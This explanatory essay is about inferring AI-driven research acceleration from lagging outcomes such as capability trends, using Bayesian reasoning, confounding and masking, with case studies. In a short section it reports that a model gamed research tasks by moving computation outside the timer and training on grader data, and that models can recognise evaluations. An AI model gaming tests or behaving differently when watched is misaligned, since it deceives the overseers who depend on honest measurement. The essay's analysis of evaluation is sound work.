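# Inferring hidden properties of AI systems from late, observable outcomes

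## What a late outcome can tell us about a property we cannot measure

AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments that help build the next ones. Their leaders want to know how much this speeds up research, but nobody can measure that directly. Measuring it would require a second copy of the company, with the same staff and computers, working through the same months without AI. Companies can see how quickly their models improve from one release to the next, so analysts watch that pace and, when it increases, try to infer the cause.

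Anthropic reasoned this way in the *System Card* (a report on safety and capabilities) that it published in April 2026 for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company had to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research, which it took to mean roughly two years of progress in one. The company's index of benchmark scores was rising faster than before, but it concluded that human researchers had produced the gains. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

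METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, later spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that progress was by then running about twice as fast as a year before, and that METR's researchers credited much of the rise to AI. The two verdicts cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other. But the observation was much the same both times, an upward bend in the trend, and each verdict depended on how that bend was explained. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a response that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (reprinted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

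We may also have to infer other properties of AI systems from late outcomes. How safely a driving system drives over millions of miles only becomes clear from crash rates after it has driven them. Whether a model is disposed to misbehave may only become clear from incident reports.

### Why not just test for it?

For a while, Anthropic could use a set of automated research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, to show that a new model lacked abilities it would probably need to speed up real research. It matched scores on the tasks to hours of skilled human work. Mythos Preview passed the four-hour and eight-hour marks on every task that Anthropic still reported, and the company no longer treats the suite as evidence that a model falls short. The model also cheated in some runs, which Anthropic caught and excluded. In one task it moved the computation outside the part of the program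 that the timer covered, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained on it.

Tasks with automatic scores are well defined, so they leave out the many parts of research that aren't. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice.

Behavioural tests have a different weakness, because a model may recognise them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. An AI model can behave this way without anyone deliberately programming it to. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that the model could often distinguish an evaluation from real use, even when it didn't say so.

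The remaining option is to ask people. Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview, and one of them thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and thought its results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the framing was poor. METR also knew from its own research how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions, that is, answers that match what people's work would show on inspection.

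### Leading and lagging

The target property is the feature of an AI system that someone wants to know but cannot measure directly. A lagging downstream indicator is a later, observable outcome that the target property helps to cause. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the outcome of interest does. A proxy is any measured quantity that analysts use in place of one they haven't measured, so leading and lagging indicators can both serve as proxies. Proxies simplify the quantities they replace. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of height in centimetres, which captures one aspect of a person's size.

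The terms "leading" and "lagging" come from economics. In late summer 1937, after the American recovery from the Depression had stopped, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research for a list of statistics that would best show when the new recession was ending. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns produced the list in six weeks (Moore, 1983, *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*). Their bulletin, *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (reprinted 1961), drew on the timing of 487 monthly or quarterly series. Moore's 1950 list had a leading group, which included stock prices and the length of the factory working week, and a lagging group, which included consumer debt and bank rates on business loans. He sorted series by timing alone, so one counted as lagging if it usually turned after the economy did.

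In workplace safety, the same two terms also have a causal meaning. Injuries and lost workdays are lagging indicators because they follow from unsafe conditions. Inspections and reports of near misses are leading indicators. The term "lagging downstream indicator" is closer to this usage, because the outcome comes late and is also a result of the property we want to know about.

Moore's lagging group ran into a difficulty that matters for AI too. Before 1938 its series missed 13% of the turning points in the business cycle; between 1948 and 1975 they missed 27%. Moore gives two reasons. Business cycles had become milder, and four of the five series were in current dollars, so inflation kept pushing them up even during recessions. The recessions were real, and the statistics failed to register them because something else was moving the numbers the other way. (The term for this is masking.)

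### From property to outcome

A causal diagram of the research case is a row of boxes with arrows between them:

how much a model helps researchers → work finished in a week → findings good enough for the next training run → abilities of the next model → its benchmark scores → pace of progress across releases

The first box is the target property and the last is the lagging downstream indicator. Anything other than the target property that changes the outcome is a rival cause, and rival causes affect different boxes in the row. New hires add to the work finished in a week. More computing power lets the company try more ideas and also train a bigger model. A human researcher's good idea adds directly to the findings. Even a change in the set of benchmarks can change the outcome while everything in the earlier boxes stays the same.

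Anthropic wants to isolate AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a rise in the pace of progress that the use of AI systems causes. It names headcount, tooling and compute as other possible causes, and notes that any of them would trigger a threshold on the overall pace. Isolating the AI part requires comparing the actual pace with a counterfactual baseline, which is what the pace would have been without the target property. We can't observe that baseline because there is no second copy of the company without the property.

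Effects also shrink along the causal chain. Anthropic expects that doubling progress would take far more than doubling each person's output, because returns to research effort diminish.

The effects also take time to appear. Anthropic points out that the faster progress leading up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models. Any contribution from Mythos Preview itself would show up in its successors. So by the time a lagging indicator provides evidence about one model, the staff are already working with another.

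The row also loops, because a better model becomes the next research assistant. This is the feedback that Anthropic is worried about. It also makes the analyst's task harder. Extra computing power in one generation produces a better model, which gives more help in the next, so this rival cause changes the target property as well as the outcome.

### Confounders, and rival causes that aren't confounders

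A confounder is a rival cause that also influences the target property or varies with it. Confounding is only half the problem with late outcomes, although people often treat it as the whole problem. An example with invented numbers shows why it is only half.

Suppose heavy use of AI adds 10 points a year to an index of capability, and a human breakthrough adds another 10 in any year when one occurs. Breakthroughs occur in three years out of ten, however much AI the staff use. An analyst has records of many years and knows which ones had heavy AI use. On average, the heavy years gain 13 points over the baseline and the light years gain 3. The difference is 10, which is the true effect of heavy AI use, so breakthroughs do not bias the estimate even though they are a rival cause.

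Now suppose breakthroughs arrive in six out of ten heavy years and one out of ten light years, perhaps because the company buys AI tools and hires star researchers when it has money to spare. Heavy years then gain an average of 16 points and light years gain 1. Because of this confounding, the analyst finds a difference of 15 points, which is 50% more than the true effect.

A second analyst has a harder job. She has one year with a gain of 10 points, can't see how much the AI helped, and must work out whether AI or a breakthrough caused the gain. She would have this problem even in the first version of the story, where breakthroughs had nothing to do with AI use. Assigning AI help at random would remove the first analyst's bias, but it wouldn't solve the second analyst's problem, because she is reasoning from an outcome back to its cause. To do that, she needs to know how often good years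 happen without much help from AI.

Anyone who looks at a single company's trend and wonders whether AI bent it is in the position of the second analyst.

### The arithmetic of working backwards

Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. In its odds form:

odds after the observation = odds before × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of it if the hypothesis is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Let the hypothesis be that AI has doubled a company's pace of progress, and let the observation be a bend in the trend. Suppose the analyst starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the doubling is real, a bend appears 90% of the time. If it isn't, a bend appears anyway 40% of the time, thanks to hiring, compute, human ideas and noise. (These are illustrative figures. Nobody has measured them.)

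If the trend bends, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 40, or 2.25, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 2.25:9, a probability of 20%. If the trend stays straight, the ratio is 10 ÷ 60, or one sixth, and the odds fall to 1:54, a little under 2%.

Out of 1,000 companies like this one, 100 have the real doubling caused by AI, and 90 of those show a bend. Of the other 900, 360 also show a bend. So 450 companies show a bend, and 90 of them, or one in five, have the real doubling. Of the 550 companies without a bend, only 10 have it.

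Seeing the bend raises the probability from 10% to 20%. This is a larger change in percentage points than the drop when the bend is absent, but it is weaker evidence, because the bend multiplies the odds by 2.25 and its absence divides them by 6.

Changing the assumptions shows what each number does. The starting point is 10% throughout.

| Chance of a bend if AI doubled the pace | Chance of a bend otherwise | After a bend | After no bend |
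|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 70% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 40% | 14% | 6.9% |

The second column determines how strongly a bend in the trend counts as evidence. An analyst who thinks trends bend all the time barely changes their estimate on seeing one, while an analyst who thinks they rarely bend goes to even odds. Investigating rival causes can lower the number in that column. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes METR's researchers, who wrote that they were confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. In doing so, they ruled out one way the trend could have bent without AI.

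According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Readers of the published version therefore have to take METR's second column largely on trust.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes that people's expectations about automated research rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not reconcile them. In Bayesian terms, they disagree about the likelihoods as well as the starting odds. Two people can start at the same 10%, see the same bend, and end at 12.5% and 50% without either making an arithmetic mistake.

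### Ruling out

A rule-out measure is informative when its result is negative but ambiguous when its result is positive. Anthropic uses the pace of progress this way. If its overall capabilities are not accelerating, it can be reasonably sure that there is no AI-driven acceleration, but if they are, it has to investigate further.

The logic is sound, but being "reasonably sure" depends on the first column of the table. A straight trend is strong evidence against a doubling only if a real doubling would nearly always bend the trend. If something else held progress back at the same time, such as a shortage of computing power, the chance of a visible bend might drop to 60%. A straight trend would then leave the hypothesis with a probability of 6.9%, which hardly rules it out.

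Anthropic's old research tasks could also only rule a property out, so they stopped being useful when models stopped failing them. Anthropic next looked at the pace of progress, but the result for Mythos Preview was immediately ambiguous.

Some late outcomes are better for ruling a property in than for ruling it out. Write *s* for the chance of the outcome when the property is present and *f* for the chance when it is absent. Seeing the outcome multiplies the odds that the property is present by *s/f*, and not seeing it divides them by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*). The second factor is larger when *f* is closer to one half than *s* is, as when *f* is 40% and *s* is 90%. For rare events, the first factor is larger. Suppose a model disposed to some serious misbehaviour produces a visible incident in 20% of quarters, and a model without the disposition produces a similar-looking one in 1%. One incident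 multiplies the odds by 20, while a quarter without one divides them by only about 1.24. The absence of incidents becomes substantial evidence only after a lot of exposure, meaning the amount of use (miles, runs, conversations) during which the outcome could have occurred.

### Surrogates run the other way

Medicine has a well-developed practice of inference in the opposite direction, from early measures to later outcomes. Doctors lower patients' blood pressure and expect fewer strokes years later. Blood pressure is a surrogate, an early measure used to predict a later outcome. An AI company also uses a surrogate when it predicts how much a model will speed up its research based on the model's scores on research tasks. The company is predicting the right end of the row of boxes from something near the left end, whereas with a lagging indicator it observes the right end and infers the left.

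A surrogate can fail even without a rival cause, if the early measure improves and the outcome doesn't. This is a current concern for AI. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of how well AI systems adhere to ethical principles, from 257 papers. More than half assess the model, and about a quarter assess how users interact with its output. The researchers found little documentation of how the measures relate to harms that users experience. Testing that relationship would require data on late outcomes, which are scarce. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in March, according to Issues in Science and Technology, that far more effort still goes into assessing systems before release than into monitoring how they perform afterwards.

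## Choosing an outcome and stating what would move it

Because data on late outcomes are scarce, it helps to decide in advance which question to use them for. "How much does AI speed up research?" could refer to how fast someone writes code, how many experiments a team finishes, or how quickly a company's models improve, and the answers can differ widely. Anthropic's technical staff estimated their own productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about four times on average, compared with using no AI, while the company estimated the effect on overall progress at less than two times. METR repeats both figures in its contribution to the system card that Anthropic published in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and suspects that the staff overestimated. Even if the staff were exactly right, both figures could be true, because staff productivity and overall progress are different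 measures.

### Stating the target

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress (for example, by doubling the pace) for reasons related to automating research.

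In the April system card, Anthropic says it cares about "the model's contribution to the pace of AI development" and wants the threshold to trigger early in the feedback loop between better models and faster research.

The size of the contribution also depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, last year's models made research 1.5 times as fast as it would have been with no AI, and this year's models make it 1.8 times as fast. The contribution of this year's models is then 1.8 compared with no AI, but only 1.2 compared with keeping last year's models. Someone who wants to know how dependent the company has become on AI needs the first figure, while someone judging the newest model needs the second. A bend in the trend reflects only the change from 1.5 to 1.8, so it can't show how much the older models were already contributing.

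The description of an outcome also needs to say how long the change must last. By September, Anthropic was looking for "a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Without "sustained", one unusually good release could meet the description by making progress look twice as fast for a few months. The company had also tightened "competitive costs" to mean within a factor of five.

A usable version of the question might be how many times faster the company's models improved between January and September 2026 than they would have with the same staff, the same computers and last year's AI tools. People could dispute the choice to hold the computers fixed, because it leaves out any gain from computers bought with money that faster research brings in. Somebody interested in the feedback loop may want to count that gain.

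### Tracing the path

Once the target is clear, the analyst can go along the causal chain from the property to the late outcome and ask, at each link, what could be measured there and what else would move it. For AI research, the list might look like this (the delays are rough guesses):

| Outcome | Delay | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Code written per researcher | Days | Wordier code, easier projects |
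| Experiments finished per month | Weeks | New hires, better tooling, more compute |
| Findings good enough for the next training run | Months | Human ideas, luck, a change in what counts as good enough |
| Benchmark scores of the next model | Months | A bigger training run, new data, practice on similar tasks |
| Pace of progress across releases | A year or more | Everything that moves progress above, plus release dates and the choice of benchmarks |

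Headcount, tooling and compute, the rival causes that Anthropic names, all affect the outcomes by the second row and continue to do so in later rows. Extra computers that let a team finish more experiments this month still contribute to the pace of progress a year later, along with every other cause added since. Later outcomes are therefore usually more confounded as well as slower to appear.

The early rows have the opposite problem. Code written per researcher responds to a better model within days, and little else changes that quickly. But producing code isn't an AI company's goal, and a researcher could write three times as much of it without learning anything new.

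Measures near the start of the chain are also easier to get. Rismani and colleagues complain that people often choose measures of AI systems based on convenience, precedent or available tools, without reasoning about the system as a whole. Making the list before collecting data partly guards against this. It also helps to write down whether each rival cause would raise or lower the outcome, since analysts tend to think of the causes that raise it and forget those that lower it.

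### One company, three different multiples

AI companies publish little about the intermediate steps in their own research, but other researchers have measured the equivalent steps in ordinary software development in detail.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

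By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because the number of developers submitting them had grown by about half. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

The 2.09 isn't the effect of AI either, because other things at the company changed over the same months. Developers had started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI to the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated, in their main analysis, that AI use had raised output by a factor of 1.46 by April 2026. Of the three figures from this rollout, 3.1, 2.09 and 1.46, only the last is an estimate of AI's effect.

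Even the 1.46 is uncertain. The simplest version of the comparison gives an average gain of 42% while a developer is using AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted, give 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods are too strict, because they treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as a time trend when AI may have caused it. They are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size. They also chose a favourable site, with no limit on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories, and advise readers to treat the result as an upper bound.

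The executive's target could also explain the gains, because engineers who know that management is counting pull requests can split their work into smaller ones. The researchers checked for this and found that the median pull request had instead grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The gains also began when each developer started using AI, and little changed when the target was announced. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gains. This is decent evidence that the engineers weren't gaming the count, but it doesn't establish how much the extra code achieved.

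The pull request count did not capture what happened later in the process, where reviewers were struggling. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each one doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure would miss many defects and outages.

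### How much of a gain reaches the end of the chain

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured six links at once in data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code. It studied autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code under the developer's supervision; and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request.

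The researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They used the previous year because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. People may also try new tools when they are already busy, so the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to a paid GitHub plan showed no lasting increase in activity, while adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a lasting increase of 23%. Most of the AI effects were much larger.

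The table gives output after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software that the developer publishes.

| Outcome | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, fitted model | All three kinds of tool, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | 3.28 (the input) | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.51 | 1.54 | 3.9 |
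| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| Projects | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.3 |

With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves. Someone who reported only lines of code would describe a far larger improvement than someone who reported only releases.

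The fitted model in the table offers an explanation. It assumes that each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort, such as reviewing and testing, and that the amount of human effort stays fixed. If output at one stage is multiplied by *A*, output at the next is multiplied by:

(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is how strongly a stage's output depends on the stage below, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other. The best fit to the autocomplete data has *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* = −3. The low *σ* means more code is a poor replacement for human effort. For example, 3.28 times as many lines leads to only (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54 times as many files. Repeating this calculation gives the rest of the column.

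The formula makes it hard to work backwards from releases to code. With these values, doubling the lines of code raises releases by 8.1%, multiplying them by 3.28 raises releases by 9.1%, and an unlimited supply of code raises them by 9.4%. These differences are small beside the standard error on the measured effect for autocomplete, a rough guide to its likely error, which is 4.1 percentage points. An analyst who saw only the releases could not tell the three cases apart. The exact figures deserve limited trust, since Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. Agents also do better than it predicts at the middle stages, probably because they help with more than writing code. But whenever fixed human effort limits the later stages, a wide range of causes will produce nearly the same late outcome.

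Samples also get smaller along the chain. The autocomplete estimate uses about 14,000 adopters for commits but about 3,500 for releases, because most developers had published nothing in the weeks before they adopted the tool and so had no baseline.

The researchers then checked whether anyone used the new software. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores. For Apple, the researchers counted ratings because they couldn't see downloads. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

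Most people would say that use is the outcome that matters, but it is also the hardest to interpret. If the new apps get little use, they may be poor, or they may be fine but people have limited time on their phones and few ways to discover apps. Demirer and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish these explanations. They also have no control group for this link, only a trend before and after AI agents arrived.

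It is often best to measure the latest link at which the expected effect is still clearly larger than the noise, along with at least one earlier link. An analyst who measures only releases, and sees them barely move, may conclude that the tools hardly work. If she also sees that commits doubled, she knows to look at what happens between commits and releases.

Neither study fully meets Anthropic's definition, which requires the contribution of a particular model. Both estimate the effect of using AI tools, whose underlying models kept changing. He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three model releases. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, when no new model had come out, and its apparent effect was as large as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues found clearer evidence among people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, soon after its launch. The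 gain in their commits levelled off and then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 appeared, which suggests that better models drove the gain. But this pattern comes from one group of early users, so it would be hard to base a threshold on it.

### Low injury rates at Texas City

The property affects all of the outcomes discussed so far. A worse mistake is to choose an outcome that the property barely affects, or doesn't affect at all.

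On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP had been reducing its personal injury rate, and managers had taken this as a sign that the refinery was safe.

A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker examined BP's five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) concludes that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The US Chemical Safety Board reached a similar conclusion about BP's Texas City refinery in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

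The injury rates were accurate, and they had improved. But most recorded injuries are slips, falls and minor burns, many of which a company can prevent with handrails, gloves and reminders. Preventing an explosion takes working instruments, sound relief systems and operators who aren't exhausted, and a level gauge can stay broken for years without adding to the injury rate.

Process safety does affect the injury rate, since explosions injure people, but explosions are so rare that in an ordinary year they contribute nothing to it. An outcome can therefore depend on a hidden property and still carry almost no information about it over the period an analyst can observe. Releases of flammable vapour are a better outcome, because weak process safety causes them directly and they happen often enough to count. The Chemical Safety Board found at least eight earlier incidents at the refinery, between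 1994 and 2004, in which the same stack had released flammable vapour.

A simple test is to ask whether the number would change, and by when, if the property became much worse tomorrow. This test would have exposed the problem with the injury rate at Texas City, which probably would not have changed until something exploded.

### How a real effect can leave the trend flat

An outcome that is on the path can still fail to move, because of the same masking that hid recessions from Moore's lagging group. In the case of AI research the arithmetic is short. Let the old pace of progress equal 1. Then:

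observed pace = AI contribution × pace without AI

Suppose the pace of research without AI would have fallen to 0.7. If AI multiplies that pace by 1.43, the observed pace stays at about 1, and the trend looks straight even though AI is making research 43% faster. If the pace without AI had fallen to 0.5, AI could have doubled the speed of research and the trend would still be straight.

The fall doesn't need to be that large, because small bends are hard to see. If an analyst can only detect a rise of 25% or more, a doubling caused by AI stays hidden whenever the pace without AI is below about 0.63. (One could argue that the AI contribution adds to the rest instead of multiplying it. That changes the numbers, but a straight trend can still hide a contribution.)

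The pace without AI might fall for ordinary reasons. A company may run short of computers or lose good people. If returns to research effort diminish, as Anthropic expects, a company with constant staff and computers will slow down.

Masking changes the earlier Bayesian calculation, in which a straight trend cut the probability of a real doubling from 10% to under 2%. If masking is common enough that a real doubling bends the trend only 50% of the time instead of 90%, then among 1,000 companies, 50 of the 100 with the doubling show no bend. Of the other 900, 540 show no bend, as before. A straight trend therefore lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8.5% (50 in 590), so the analyst learns almost nothing from it.

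This may be slightly too pessimistic, because whatever holds back the pace will also make bends rarer at companies without the doubling. If their chance of a bend drops from 40% to 20%, a straight trend lowers the probability of a doubling to 6.5%, and a bend raises it to 22%. So masking can make a bend stronger evidence of a doubling, but a straight trend is still weak evidence against one.

Anthropic can therefore use the pace as a rule-out measure only if the pace without AI has held up. It gave a reason to doubt this in September, when it wrote that internal use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", although it saw no clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. If AI is helping to maintain the rate, the rate would be lower without it, which is consistent with masking. The company doesn't say how much lower, and "a key factor"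 could describe an AI contribution of 1.1 or 1.8.

### Does masking matter for the threshold?

There is a good reply to all this, which is that Anthropic's threshold is about the pace itself. The policy asks whether the pace of AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that likely relate to automation. If the pace has not accelerated, the answer is no, whatever was holding it back. Masking can hide a contribution, but it can't hide a doubling of the pace, because a masked doubling is one in which the pace didn't double. And the pace is what governments and everybody else have to keep up with. For a threshold worded like this, a straight trend is close to decisive, apart from noise and delay. (Anthropic does warn about delay: it says that it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration.)

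The reply works for the threshold as worded, but not for the model's contribution, which is what Anthropic told readers in April it cares about. Suppose the pace of progress has stayed at 1 at two companies. At the first, AI contributes nothing and the rest of the research is going as well as ever. At the second, AI has doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage has halved it. If the chips arrive and the AI contribution stays the same, the second company's pace will double, but its feedback loop may have been running for months by then. A threshold meant to trigger early should distinguish these two companies, and the pace of progress can't do so until the shortage ends.

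## Telling a real change in the outcome from noise

If a threshold depends on the pace of progress, an analyst first has to establish whether the pace has changed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its capability trend had bent upward. It later described the bend as a level shift, meaning a one-time jump after which progress continues at the old rate. In November it decided that a slope change, meaning a lasting change in the rate, fitted the scores better. These assessments all concerned the trend's shape rather than its cause.

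### Putting every model on one scale

An analyst needs comparable scores over several years to see a trend, and no single benchmark provides them. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. Nearly all recent models would score very high on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale.

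Their method is a version of item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

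Nobody can observe *C*, *D* or *α* directly, so the researchers chose the values that predicted the observed scores with the smallest squared error. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The missing scores do little harm as long as the benchmarks overlap. If one model took benchmarks A and B, and another took B and C, benchmark B connects the two models.

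The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every *C* and *D*, or if we double them all and halve every *α*. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and steepness 2, it predicts 31% and 79%, so this harder test separates the two models much better.

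Epoch AI, the research institute where three of the five researchers work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the ECI uses an easier-to-read scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A single number doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. An index with more coding benchmarks would therefore give them a higher score. The method also uses each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

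### Too few hard tests

The S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so a benchmark is most useful for measuring models that score around 50%. On a benchmark as steep as WinoGrande, an error of 2 percentage points in the score changes the estimated capability by 0.08 for a model that scores 50%, and by about 0.4 for one that scores 95%. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so these errors are equivalent to under two months of progress and about nine months, respectively.

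The newest model is usually near the flat end of the curve. When Anthropic placed Mythos Preview on its own version of the index, most of the benchmarks were below the model's level. The company attributes the large uncertainty in the model's score to the shortage of harder benchmarks.

Adding new, hard benchmarks only partly solves this. Few models have done well on them, so their difficulty is uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates it. A model that does well on a benchmark whose difficulty is overestimated will be rated too highly.

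Some statistical adjustments for uncertain scores can make a jump harder to see. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, estimates capability in a similar way and finds that the error varies a lot between models. It pulls the least certain scores towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month. This is reasonable for a price index, but it would hide part of a new model's lead if that model really were far ahead of the others. Epoch has also changed its method, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty and to compare models directly.

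### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few evaluations link the internal scores to the external ones, so AECI numbers aren't comparable with Epoch's.

To test for acceleration, Anthropic takes each of its models' highest score across settings and keeps only the models that beat every earlier Anthropic model. It picks one of these frontier models as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after, and divides the late slope by the early slope. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled.

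For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the test with three breakpoints, one at each of the previous three frontier models. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so someone could choose a result to support the claim that progress had not quite doubled or that it had quadrupled.

A short calculation explains much of the spread. Anthropic gave the figures for it soon afterwards, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A straight line through its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview lay about 5.8 points above that line, which puts it 5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months, ahead of schedule. If the earlier models lay exactly on the line, then:

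slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 ÷ (13.6 × years since the breakpoint)

| Time from the breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

The jump is 5.8 points in every row, and only the time over which the analyst spreads it changes. The table doesn't reproduce Anthropic's numbers, because the real models did not lie exactly on the line or come out at these intervals. But it shows that one high score can produce most of a range like 1.86 to 4.3 without any measurement error. The largest ratios come from comparing two models released a couple of months apart, which is weak evidence about a trend.

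### The effect of counting only frontier models

Counting only record-setting models makes sense because companies also release small, cheap models, and including those would make the trend depend on how many came out recently. But the rule also has side effects.

Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored only about 1 point above the old line. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes it as almost exactly on the line. Because it scored below Mythos Preview, it did not enter the slope-ratio test. Opus 4.8, released in May, was also left out because it did not advance the frontier, according to Anthropic (2026). Two releases that might have counted against an acceleration therefore had no effect on the measure. One can reasonably reply that they belonged to a less capable line of models and were never meant to beat Mythos Preview, but a reader who saw only the slope ratio would not know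 about them.

The rule also favours models that are overrated by chance, because a model joins the frontier if its estimated score is the highest so far. Once an overrated model joins, the next model has to beat its inflated score.

### What the checks can catch

Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Where the refits disagree, the result depends heavily on which benchmarks are included.

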